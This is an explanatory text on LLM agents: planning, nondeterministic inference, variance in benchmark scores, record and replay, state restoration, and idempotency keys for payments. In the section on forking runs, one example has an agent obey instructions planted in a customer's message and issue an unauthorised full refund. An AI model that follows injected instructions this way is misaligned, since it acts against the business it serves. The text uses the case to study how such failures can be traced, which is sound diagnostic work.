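When the same model wrote and carried out the plan, planning without seeing the screen lowered the completion rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. A small model gained from planning because a much stronger one wrote the plan. The effect varied by application. Sonnet-5's completed tasks fell from 35 to 14 of 47 in spreadsheets but rose from 14 to 18 of 23 in the code editor VS Code. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the overall loss to the difficulty of anticipating what the screen will show. Merging five independently written plans into one program let 27 of 55 tasks that had needed several attempts succeed on the first.

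### Planning, replanning and acting step by step

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a plan helps an agent finish its task, using three models on four benchmarks, with three runs of each combination. It compared a ReAct agent, agents with fixed and revisable plans, and a ReAct agent that received a plan in its input but could depart from it. The table gives success rates for simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) and tasks on websites (WebArena).

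| Benchmark | Model | Step by step | Plan as input | Fixed plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |
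| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 31.5% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 31.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 36.4% |

Replanning beat a fixed plan in all three household comparisons, but in only seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark overall, which include the web benchmark Mind2Web. The fixed plan also beat the step-by-step agent in seven of the twelve. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Fixing the plan in advance is therefore less of a handicap here than on OSWorld, perhaps because the plans' steps were broad and left the executor room to respond. The environments also change little except through the agent's own actions, so the benchmarks don't test what happens when a colleague intervenes.

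Two more elaborate designs scored highest. One divides the task among several workers, and it solved the most software bugs with every model. The other carries out several plans separately and keeps the best result, which raised DeepSeek's score on ALFWorld to 91.8 percent. That method needs a fresh copy of the environment for each plan, so it couldn't be used to choose between ways of paying a real invoice.

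Giving a plan to a ReAct agent made little difference, and the agent often didn't follow it. On the household, software and Mind2Web tasks, the agent carried out the declared steps in order in 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On WebArena the range was 42 to 68 percent. These figures are rough, because the software's ratings of whether a run had followed its plan matched human ratings only weakly, and the human raters agreed about as weakly with each other.

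### What a reviewer approves

Many agents show the user a plan and wait for approval. The scope of that approval depends on the agent's design. If the agent then works step by step, the user has approved an intention that the agent may not follow. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), accepting a plan also switches the session to a different permission mode, which may let the agent edit files without asking each time. The handbook warns that this is not blanket permission for any method, but the mode change affects what the agent can do next regardless of the user's opinion of any individual step.

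If software enforces the plan, approving it means approving every branch, including those no one expects to run. Foerster and colleagues say one benefit of an explicit plan is that it can be inspected before it runs, but few users would carefully read 213 lines and 40 branches. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Even a careful reader may not be able to predict whether a plan will succeed. When Oota and colleagues had a model grade plans for the household tasks, the grades barely correlated with the agent's success (the strongest correlation was 0.18). However, most of the grades were high, which tends to weaken correlations, and a human expert might judge better.

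Even a reviewer who understands every line can't be sure what the commands will do. A person who approves the six `chartlib` commands approves a rule for acting, and its effect depends on the line in `requirements.txt`, the packages that `pip` finds that day, and the commits on the server. Approving `git push`, for example, means approving whatever the local branch contains when the command runs.

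Some software doesn't ensure that the approved action is the one that runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined this problem in several agent frameworks. Of the eight cases it could measure, three passed, one partly passed and four failed. In five cases, a used approval worked again after the run returned to an earlier saved state, because the approval had no expiry date or unique number.

An approval can instead refer to a particular change in a particular state. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system in which the user approves the concrete result and the approval is valid for one execution. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorizes the payment. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system for agents that control devices, likewise ties an authorization to the state at the time, so a later change requires a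 new check or protection by the device's provider.

For the library update, the reviewer could tie the approval to a specific commit, or to the conditions that the version line is still as shown and the tests pass on the merged code. The colleague's typo correction would cancel the first kind of approval. The second kind would allow the update even if someone had added a note elsewhere in the project that reads "do not move to 2.0 before Friday". Conditional writes involve the same trade-off between checking the version and checking the facts.

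## Why an agent's run seldom repeats

Suppose a reviewer ties the `chartlib` approval to one commit, restores the project to that commit, and starts the agent again. A step-by-step agent may still issue different commands the second time, even if nothing in the environment has changed, because the model's output varies.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token it knows. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. At temperature τ, a token i with score l_i has the probability

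p_i = e^(l_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(l_j/τ).

Suppose the text so far ends with "Let me", and only two tokens can come next: "search", with a score of 2.0, and "check", with 1.9. The server picks "search" 52.5 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 73 percent of the time at temperature 0.1. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so by convention the server takes the highest-scoring token, which here is always "search".

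A fixed random seed or a temperature of 0 removes chance from the choice of each token. Neither fixes the scores the model assigns to possible tokens, and when two scores are almost equal, a tiny change in either can reverse their order.

### How other people's requests change the scores

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take the numbers 1230, 4 and 4 on a machine that keeps three significant digits:

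- (1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 both times.
- 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240, because 1238 rounds to 1240.

In a more extreme case from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable timing of a graphics chip's cores is not the main reason the order of addition varies, although many engineers had assumed it was. The lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one chip and got identical results each time. The programs that run a language model also normally add in a fixed order.

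However, that order depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server processes several users' requests together as a *batch* to use the chip efficiently. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts. In the example above, a single core computes (1230 + 4) + 4. If a second core adds the two fours, the server computes 1230 + (4 + 4) instead.

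The server can be deterministic in the sense used here, because the same set of requests gives the same results. But a user controls only one of those requests, and the others are hidden inputs that nobody can normally supply again. These hidden inputs are part of z_t in the notation for a run.

It also matters whether the server has kept its earlier calculations. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that a server groups its additions differently if it processes 100 tokens and then generates 50 than if it processes all 150 at once. An agent's harness sends back a growing history at every step, and the server may still hold its calculations for that text or may have discarded them and have to redo them.

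### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

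The remedy is to add the numbers in each sum in the same order, whatever the batch size. With such *batch-invariant* software, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after one improvement.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Two widely used programs for running open models, vLLM and SGLang, now include modes based on this idea. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these modes give bit-for-bit identical logits. One test ran the same prompt alone and in batches of different sizes. Another compared the logits from writing a response with those from reading the same response back in. The table gives the share of identical pairs for two small models, with the same attention software throughout.

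| Program and mode | Llama3.1-8B, batch changed | Llama3.1-8B, written or read | Gemma3-4B, batch changed | Gemma3-4B, written or read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 60% | 14% | 24% | 1% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 100% | 100% | 65% | 1% |
| SGLang, default | 53% | 15% | 27% | 1% |
| SGLang, deterministic | 100% | 100% | 70% | 1% |

A mode that works perfectly for one model can fail for another. Qin and colleagues built their own server, whose results matched in every comparison they made, though it is slower than the default modes. Their test is stricter than most users need, since a difference in the last digit of a logit usually doesn't change the chosen token. Xin and colleagues compared the model's answers, which are closer to what a user would notice. When they changed only the load on SGLang in its default mode, the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

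Speed is still the main obstacle to deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing deterministic output can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 percent, and suggests that this may be why few services offered it at the start of the year. Several later systems slow generation much less. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the default, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant instead of changing the arithmetic, and reports 5.4 to 6.9 percent overhead. *CoRun* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant software. The developers made these measurements themselves, on models and workloads they chose.

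All of these remedies require control of the server. Someone who rents a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting on a best-effort basis, warning that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It also added a code that users can check to see whether the company has changed its servers' configuration. Microsoft warns that responses can still vary when the seed and the code both match. With some newer models, users can't set the temperature to 0. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Recording a model's outputs avoids having to generate them again, but only for a run that has already happened.

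### How a small difference grows

A small difference in wording, such as "Queens, New York" instead of "New York City", barely changes the meaning and is harmless in a single answer, but in an agent's run it can lead to a different command.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same task, both at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to the `Paginator` class in Django, a Python web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, whose path the model had assumed, and the second searched the whole directory. They got different output and then made different edits. The first run put the method in the wrong place, which broke the file's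 syntax, and the second solved the task.

The runs separated before either had issued a command, so the environment can't have caused the split. The split may not have caused the failure, because in the first run the model was looking in the correct file and made many more choices before it wrote the faulty edit. To settle this, someone would have to restart many runs from each side of the split and compare the success rates.

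Once two runs have issued different commands, their later states and observations can differ too. The runs may still end up with the same files, but if the harness keeps the whole conversation, their histories will remain different.

Longer runs have more chances to diverge. Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls, and each would repeat exactly 98 percent of the time given an identical history. The chance that the whole run repeats is then 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Some of the other 64 percent of runs may still end the same way, because many changes in wording lead to the same command.

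Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied where repeated runs of a working product tend to diverge. Their agent answers questions about software by searching its documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each and examined 8,092 pairs of runs that had given different answers. In 43.9 percent of these pairs, the first difference was in the searches, and often the agent had started with a different number of them. In 18 percent, the searches and other recorded steps matched, and only the final text differed. These shares depend partly on how similar two searches must be to count as the same, and Gupta and colleagues did not test other thresholds.

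### How much scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how this affects test results by running agents on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and harness. At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the score ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and was above 1.5 in three of the six combinations. The standard deviation was never lower at temperature 0 than at the model's usual setting, although the runs stayed identical slightly longer. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler harness, the median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. At both settings, the runs typically diverged within the first 1 percent of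 the trajectory.

Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse without making its score more stable. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the bugs at temperature 1 but only 20.4 percent at temperature 0, about a third fewer, and the standard deviation was 1.0 point at both settings.

With such variation, a lead of two points between two agents that ran once each is weak evidence that one is better. For a standard deviation σ and a true difference d, the number of runs that each agent needs is roughly

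n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/d².

The two constants correspond to the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

Total scores understate how much individual results vary, because a success lost on one bug often cancels a success gained on another. DeepSWE-preview with the larger harness scored between 31.6 and 37.0 percent in its ten runs. But over five runs, it solved 52.9 percent of the bugs at least once and only 15.5 percent every time, so its results were mixed on about 37 percent of the bugs.

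### Variation from the environment

SWE-bench Verified starts every run from the same code, but the machine it runs on can differ. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks. It varied only the computing resources, such as memory, available to each task's container (an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine).

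Under the strictest of six settings, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount of resources, even for a moment. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8 percent of the tasks. With three times the recommended amount, they ended only 2.1 percent, but the agent's score hardly changed because the agent would have failed most of the additional completed tasks anyway. With no limit, infrastructure errors ended 0.5 percent of the tasks, and the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting.

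Most of that gain came after crashes had become rare, so something else must explain it. Anthropic found that generous limits let the agent use methods that need more resources. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote code for the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. A ranking of models could therefore depend on the memory limit, because some models' usual approaches fail when it is tight.

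The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless the resources are known to match. It has also noticed that scores change with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but the company hasn't measured this. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

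The environment can also alter a run without directly affecting any result. For example, the testing program `pytest` prints how long the tests took, so one run may print "2 passed in 0.31s" and another "2 passed in 0.34s", although the code and the outcome are the same. Even a deterministic model may then choose different words, because the history it receives as input has changed.

Test designers can remove many of these differences by controlling the starting state. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 23 real, self-hosted business applications. It fixes the software versions, settings and starting data, and restores everything before each task. This makes s_0 nearly the same every time, although the applications still show the current date unless someone also sets the clock back.

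Nobody can restore a live website in this way, so studies that use the open web measure a mixture. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran web-search agents 64 times on each question in a benchmark called GAIA. They split the variation in the results into two parts: σ_b², which comes from differences between questions, and σ_w², which comes from differences between attempts at one question. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the first part's share of the total:

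ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with search had an ICC of 0.30, which means that about 70 percent of the variation was between attempts at the same question. GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.63. But a low ICC can also mean that the questions are about equally hard for the agent, and GPT-4o got only 6.6 percent of these right. The measure also doesn't separate the web's effects from the model's, because a changed search result, a different sampled token and a reply that missed the 120-second deadline all count as variation between attempts. To isolate the environment's share, researchers would have to hold the agent's choices constant, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did when they replaced the model with a fixed rule.

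### At least once, or every time

Two measures describe how an agent performs over repeated runs. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability ρ and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k and pass^k = ρ^k.

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

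In practice ρ is unknown, so testers run each task m times and count the successes, c. They then work out what would happen if they picked k of those m runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. In 28 of them both runs succeed, and in only one do both fail, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62, and pass@2 is 44/45, or 0.98.

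Two agents can both succeed 90 percent of the time on average but have different chances on individual tasks. The even agent has a 0.9 chance of success on every task. The uneven agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 0.8 chance on the rest.

| Measure | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@2 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| pass^2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
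| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The even agent's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. For the uneven agent it is the average of 1 and 0.8^8, which is (1 + 0.17)/2, or 0.58. In general, if two agents have the same average success rate, the one whose rates differ more between tasks has the higher pass^k and the lower pass@k. The two measures can therefore rank the agents in opposite orders.

The average success rate shows no difference between these agents. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that averaging over tasks hides where the failures are, and that repeated runs of each task are needed to find them. With one run per task, both agents would fail about one task in ten, and only repeated runs would show that the uneven agent's failures always fall in the same half of the tasks.

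pass@k leaves out the cost of the failed attempts. It suits a programmer who can generate eight patches, test them all and keep one that works. But somebody or something has to recognize the good one, and the failures have to be harmless. An agent that deletes a production database in seven runs and finishes the task in the eighth counts as a success under pass@8.

pass^k is closer to what a company needs if its agent handles the same kind of refund every day. It still conceals which tasks are risky. The uneven agent's 0.58 is an average that applies to no actual task, since a customer with one of the harder tasks has only a 17 percent chance of eight successes in a row. It also treats a single failure in eight runs the same as eight failures, and a polite refusal the same as a lost database.

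More runs make these estimates more precise only for the tasks in the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu show that if testers run M randomly chosen tasks N times each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for all tasks of that kind, is

(v + e/N)/M,

where v is the variance of the success rates between tasks and e is the average of ρ(1 − ρ). For the even agent, v is 0, so further runs can shrink the error towards nothing. For the uneven agent, v is 0.01. With 100 tasks, the standard error can't fall below 1 percentage point however often the testers repeat them, because they may have drawn too many tasks from the easier half or too few.

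The formulas for ρ also assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share an environment may not be. If a remote service is down one day in ten and the agent fails only on those days, its success rate is 90 percent. Eight runs on the same day will all succeed or all fail, so the chance of eight successes is 0.9, not the 0.43 that independence would imply. Retrying on a day when the service is down doesn't help.

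## What can be recorded and run again

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $400 invoice. It reads the invoice from a file, sends a request to an online payment service, and adds a line to `ledger.csv`. The next day, an accountant discovers that the money went to an old account number. The agent might act differently if it were run again, so the accountant has to start with whatever the company saved from the original run.

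### Four procedures called replay

People use the word "replay" for four procedures, which need different records and run different parts of the system again.

| Procedure | What must be saved | What runs again | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back the log | Observations, actions and results | Nothing | Which account number did the agent send? |
| Harness replay | Every response from the model and the tools | The harness | Did a fault in the harness change the number? |
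| Action replay | The starting state and the actions | The actions, without the model | Which command changed the ledger? |
| Fork | The state and the history at one step | The whole agent, from that step onward | How often would the agent choose this account? |

Neither the log nor harness replay can show whether the agent would send the same number again. Replay returns the model's recorded responses and has none for a new prompt.

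*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a paper on a tool for recording agent runs, divides replay into four modes that only partly match these. The "forensic" mode executes nothing, and the "mocked" mode runs the harness with stored model responses. The "exact" and "semantic" modes both call a live model, either the original or a different one. Neither is action replay, since a live model may issue new actions.

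### Record and replay for ordinary programs

Programmers had a similar problem long before language models. A bug that appears once in a thousand runs is hard to study, because it probably won't appear in the next run. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a Linux debugging tool developed at Mozilla that records one run of a program and repeats it as often as the programmer likes.

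rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic. It draws a boundary around the program, saves everything that crosses into it, and lets the processor recompute the rest. Take a program that reads a number from a file, multiplies it by the current time, and does a million further calculations on the result. rr saves the number and the time. On replay, it supplies both where the program asks for them, and the million calculations come out as before.

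A Linux program gets most of its inputs through *system calls*, requests to the operating system to, for example, read a file or check the clock. For most system calls, rr replays the program by copying the recorded results into its memory instead of carrying out the request again. Replaying a program that deleted a file therefore does not delete the file again.

Timing is also an input, so when a signal interrupts the program, rr records how many conditional branches (points where the code can take one of two paths) the processor has completed and what its registers contain. During replay, rr delivers the signal at the same point. rr also runs only one thread at a time, so it doesn't have to record which of two threads reached a piece of memory first.

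Four of the five test workloads took 1.49 to 1.79 times as long when recorded. The fifth, which compiled a large program using many short-lived parallel processes, took 7.85 times as long. Replaying a file-copying program took 0.72 times as long as the original run, because the system calls did less work during replay.

The method fails if an input reaches the program without being recorded, for example when another process writes directly into memory it shares with the program. rr turns off the common kinds of sharing to prevent this.

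### Recording an agent from outside

In an agent, the harness is the natural part to run again. It is ordinary software, so it will normally do the same thing if it receives the same responses. The model is not run again, because recomputing its output may give different text.

Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, presents agrepl, which records an agent's network traffic. It works as follows:

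1. The developer runs `agrepl record -- python agent.py`. agrepl starts the agent and routes its web traffic through a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the network.
2. The proxy forwards each request to the model or an online service, passes the response back, and saves both.
3. Later, the developer runs `agrepl run run-010`, which names the saved run. agrepl finds the original command and starts the agent program again.
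4. When the program sends a request, agrepl computes a key from it and returns the stored response that has the same key. Nothing leaves the machine.
5. The harness acts on the response and sends its next request, and so on until the program ends.

agrepl's documentation calls replay "a lookup, not a re-execution". That is true of the model and the online services, but the agent program does run again.

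Mudasiru reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads and a 98.3 percent drop in the median time per step. The time saving is expected because a lookup replaces a call to a remote model. Five workloads are a narrow test, and a network proxy can't capture what the agent does locally. If the agent deleted a folder in the original run, the replayed harness will issue the same deletion on the current disk unless the files are isolated.

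Some recording software saves only the exchanges with the model. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026), for example, describes saving them in a file called a cassette. If the agent's tools then run live, the replay can stall. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, NovaFabric replayed ten recorded runs without calling a live model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight stalled while trying to reach real machines, because NovaFabric had substituted the model's responses but not the tools'. NovaFabric has a separate safeguard that replaces risky tools with stubs that do nothing. Without such a safeguard, replaying the invoice run would send a second payment.

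A saved run averaged 76 kilobytes, and any effect of recording on running time was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between runs.

### An agent built on its log

agrepl adds a recorder to an existing agent, whereas Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, builds the agent around the log. In the resulting system, ActiveGraph, the agent's working data can change only through events added to the end of a log. If e_i is the i-th event and F is a fixed rule for applying an event, the working data after i events are

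g_i = F(g_(i−1), e_i).

Anyone with the log can start from an empty g_0 and rebuild the data as they were after any event, much as a bank can work out a balance from past deposits and withdrawals. Programmers call this *event sourcing*. The data g_i include the agent's questions, documents and conclusions, but not the state of the machine.

ActiveGraph uses small routines called behaviours, which react to events, and has no central loop. In Nakajima's example, which researches companies for an investor, event 2 records the user's goal. A planning behaviour reacts by adding a company to the data in event 4. Another behaviour reacts to the new company by asking a model for research questions in event 7. ActiveGraph stores the model's response under a hash of the whole request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. The hash is a short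 code that changes if any part of the request changes.

On replay, ActiveGraph looks up each request by its hash. It has two modes:

- **Permissive replay** uses every stored response that matches and sends any other request to a live model. A developer who has edited one prompt can then see what follows from the change.
- **Strict replay** runs the behaviours again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference.

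Replay works only if behaviours use ActiveGraph whenever they read the clock, draw random numbers or contact outside services, but nothing enforces this while the agent runs. A behaviour that reads the clock directly passes permissive replay but fails strict replay, which identifies the event where the replay differed from the recording.

An error-free strict replay proves that the harness produces the same log from the recorded responses. Nakajima calls such a replay a proof that the run is reproducible, but a live model might still respond differently.

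The example run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two executions produced identical logs. However, both used responses supplied with the software, so the test doesn't show how well ActiveGraph replays a run it recorded live.

### Which response belongs to which request

Matching by hash can be too strict. If the harness puts today's date in every prompt, every hash changes the next day and no stored response matches. It can also be too loose, as when an agent checks a payment twice and gets "pending" and then "completed". The two requests are identical, so a key made only from the tool's name and arguments is the same for both.

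Returning the responses in their recorded order solves that problem but fails when the agent makes the same calls in a different order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls `get_submission` and then `get_policy`. If a new prompt reverses the calls, a fixed sequence returns the wrong data, even though the order doesn't matter to the task. The paper proposes a stand-in for each tool that selects a response based on the arguments and the simulated state of the session. For the payment check, that state could include whether the payment has gone through.

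*Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires a request to match in both position and content. This is suitable for reconstructing one particular run, but it would reject the reordered calls. Under any matching rule, some requests may have no match, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for handling them.

### Repeating the actions

Action replay sends the recorded commands to a copy of the original environment. It can show which command overwrote a file, or whether stricter permissions would have prevented the overwrite.

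A replay runs the same commands, but they may refer to different things. Suppose the agent started a web server, which the system numbered as process 4312, and later stopped it with `kill 4312`. In the replay, the server will probably have a different number, so the command fails or stops some other process. A `pip install` command may fetch a newer version of a package. An exact action replay therefore needs the outside events w_t as well as the starting state.

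Repeating an agent's actions can also be slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that returns a coding agent to an earlier step by copying the old files back, restarting the agent and repeating its actions up to that point. This took 14.2 seconds, of which repeating the actions took 51 percent and copying the files took 4 percent.

### Continuing from an earlier step

A fork returns the agent to an earlier step and lets it choose again. Because the model's choices vary, one continuation is little evidence, so Shah runs many continuations from each step and compares how often they end badly. In one example, a customer's message contains planted instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation.

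Restarting before the order lookup may prevent the refund even if the lookup didn't cause the refund, because the agent also makes the later decision again. Shah therefore looks for the latest step from which restarting still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. The method found the right step in an artificial three-step run with a known cause, but Shah excludes tools with real side effects.

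Forking a run, or starting a copy of it from an earlier step, requires both the history h_t and the system state s_t. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* recommends saving the result of every model and tool call in a database, then forking just before the step that went wrong. DBOS, which develops software for this, claims that the fork restores the agent's exact state, but the saved results can restore only the history, not the files. If the original run renamed `report.txt` at step 12, a fork from step 10 has a history in which `report.txt` exists, although the file on disk already has its new name.

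*Repair or Resample?* also returns recorded results up to a chosen step and then runs live, but it states explicitly that its guarantee requires someone to reset, isolate or restore any relevant external state.

### Restoring the system state

Each of the common methods restores only part of the system state.

| Method | What it restores | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Git reset | Project files that Git tracks | Other files, installed packages, running programs |
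| New container from a saved image | The files in the image | Running programs, folders shared with the host |
| File-system snapshot | All files on one file system | Memory, other disks |
| Process checkpoint | A program's memory, child processes and open-file records | The contents of its files |
| Full sandbox snapshot | The sandbox's files and memory | Everything outside the sandbox |
| Database rollback | Data changed by an unfinished transaction | Committed changes, messages already sent |

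A process checkpoint can restore complicated software. *OneBarrier* (2026) reports restoring a running PostgreSQL database server, whose several processes share memory, with byte-identical data. A checkpoint can also shorten a replay, since only the part of the log recorded after the checkpoint has to run again.

Restored files and memory need to come from the same moment. If only the files are restored, a text editor that is still running may save its newer copy over them. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that pairs a process checkpoint with a file-system snapshot for this purpose. E2B, a service that runs sandboxes for agents, briefly pauses a sandbox to copy its files and memory together, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026).

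In tests by Dong and colleagues, E2B took about 1.07 seconds to save a sandbox and 0.42 seconds to restore it. Their own system, DeltaBox, took about 0.011 seconds to save and usually 0.002 seconds to restore. It is faster because it saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In their workloads, an average step changed 12.2 percent of the memory and about 0.005 percent of the file data. When DeltaBox saves a state, it makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. To restore that state, it switches back to the old layers and starts a copy of the program that it froze when it saved the state. DeltaBox doesn't restore the operating system's kernel or files outside the project folder.

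In a database, a *transaction* is a group of changes that take effect together when the program commits them. Until then, a rollback discards them, with a few exceptions. In PostgreSQL, for example, a rollback doesn't reset the counter that numbers new rows, so the next invoice may be number 8 even though there is no number 7. After the commit, other users may build on the new data, and restoring an old backup would also erase their work.

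### Paying twice

None of these methods can reverse the $400 payment, because the payment service runs on somebody else's computers. Neither reading back the log nor replaying the harness with recorded tool responses sends another payment. But during the replay, the harness receives the original confirmation and may add a ledger entry for a payment it didn't make.

Action replay sends the request again, so the company has now paid $800. A fork from before the payment can also lead to a second payment. The restored ledger has no record of the first, so even an agent that checks it carefully will have good reason to pay.

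The company can ask for the extra $400 back. A refund is a *compensating action*, which offsets an earlier effect without removing it. The balances may return to their old values, but both accounts will have two more entries, and the payment service may keep a fee. The supplier may already have shipped more goods because of the second payment. The payment therefore counts as reversible only if "the same state" means the same balance rather than the same history.

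Dong and colleagues list two alternatives to compensation. The remote service can offer its own transactions, which the harness commits only when the run is final. Or the harness can delay the payment request until nobody will want to return to an earlier step. This works for a payment at the end of a task, but not if the agent needs the confirmation number for its next step.

### Idempotency keys

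An *idempotency key* is the unique key, mentioned earlier, that some payment services accept with each request. For the invoice, it could work as follows:

1. The harness creates the key `invoice-7731` and sends it with the payment request.
2. The service makes the payment and stores the key with its response, as one operation.
3. The network loses the response, so the harness doesn't know whether the payment went through.
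4. The harness sends the same request with the same key. The service finds the key and returns the stored response without paying again.

Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it gives less protection than attaching an idempotency key to the request. In a test from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn, but the request timed out. The agent listed the account's recent posts, then published the announcement again. The original request had only been delayed, and it later went through, creating a duplicate. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, because the list of posts became outdated after the agent read it. In another test, the same model attached a key to a Mastodon post, and a retry after a timeout didn't create a duplicate.

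The key has to stay the same for every attempt at one payment and differ between payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

k = hash(agent, type of action, content of the request, time interval).

Suppose the time interval is one hour. If the harness recomputes the key for each attempt, a request at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 have different keys, and the supplier receives two payments. But two separate payments with identical details at 10:10 and 10:40 have the same key, so the service ignores one of them. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems.

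The choice of key also matters for replay. If somebody forks the run a week later, a key that includes the time will be different, so the service will pay the invoice again. The same happens with a random key if the harness generates it after the restored step. A key based on the invoice number still prevents a second payment, as long as the service hasn't deleted its old keys.

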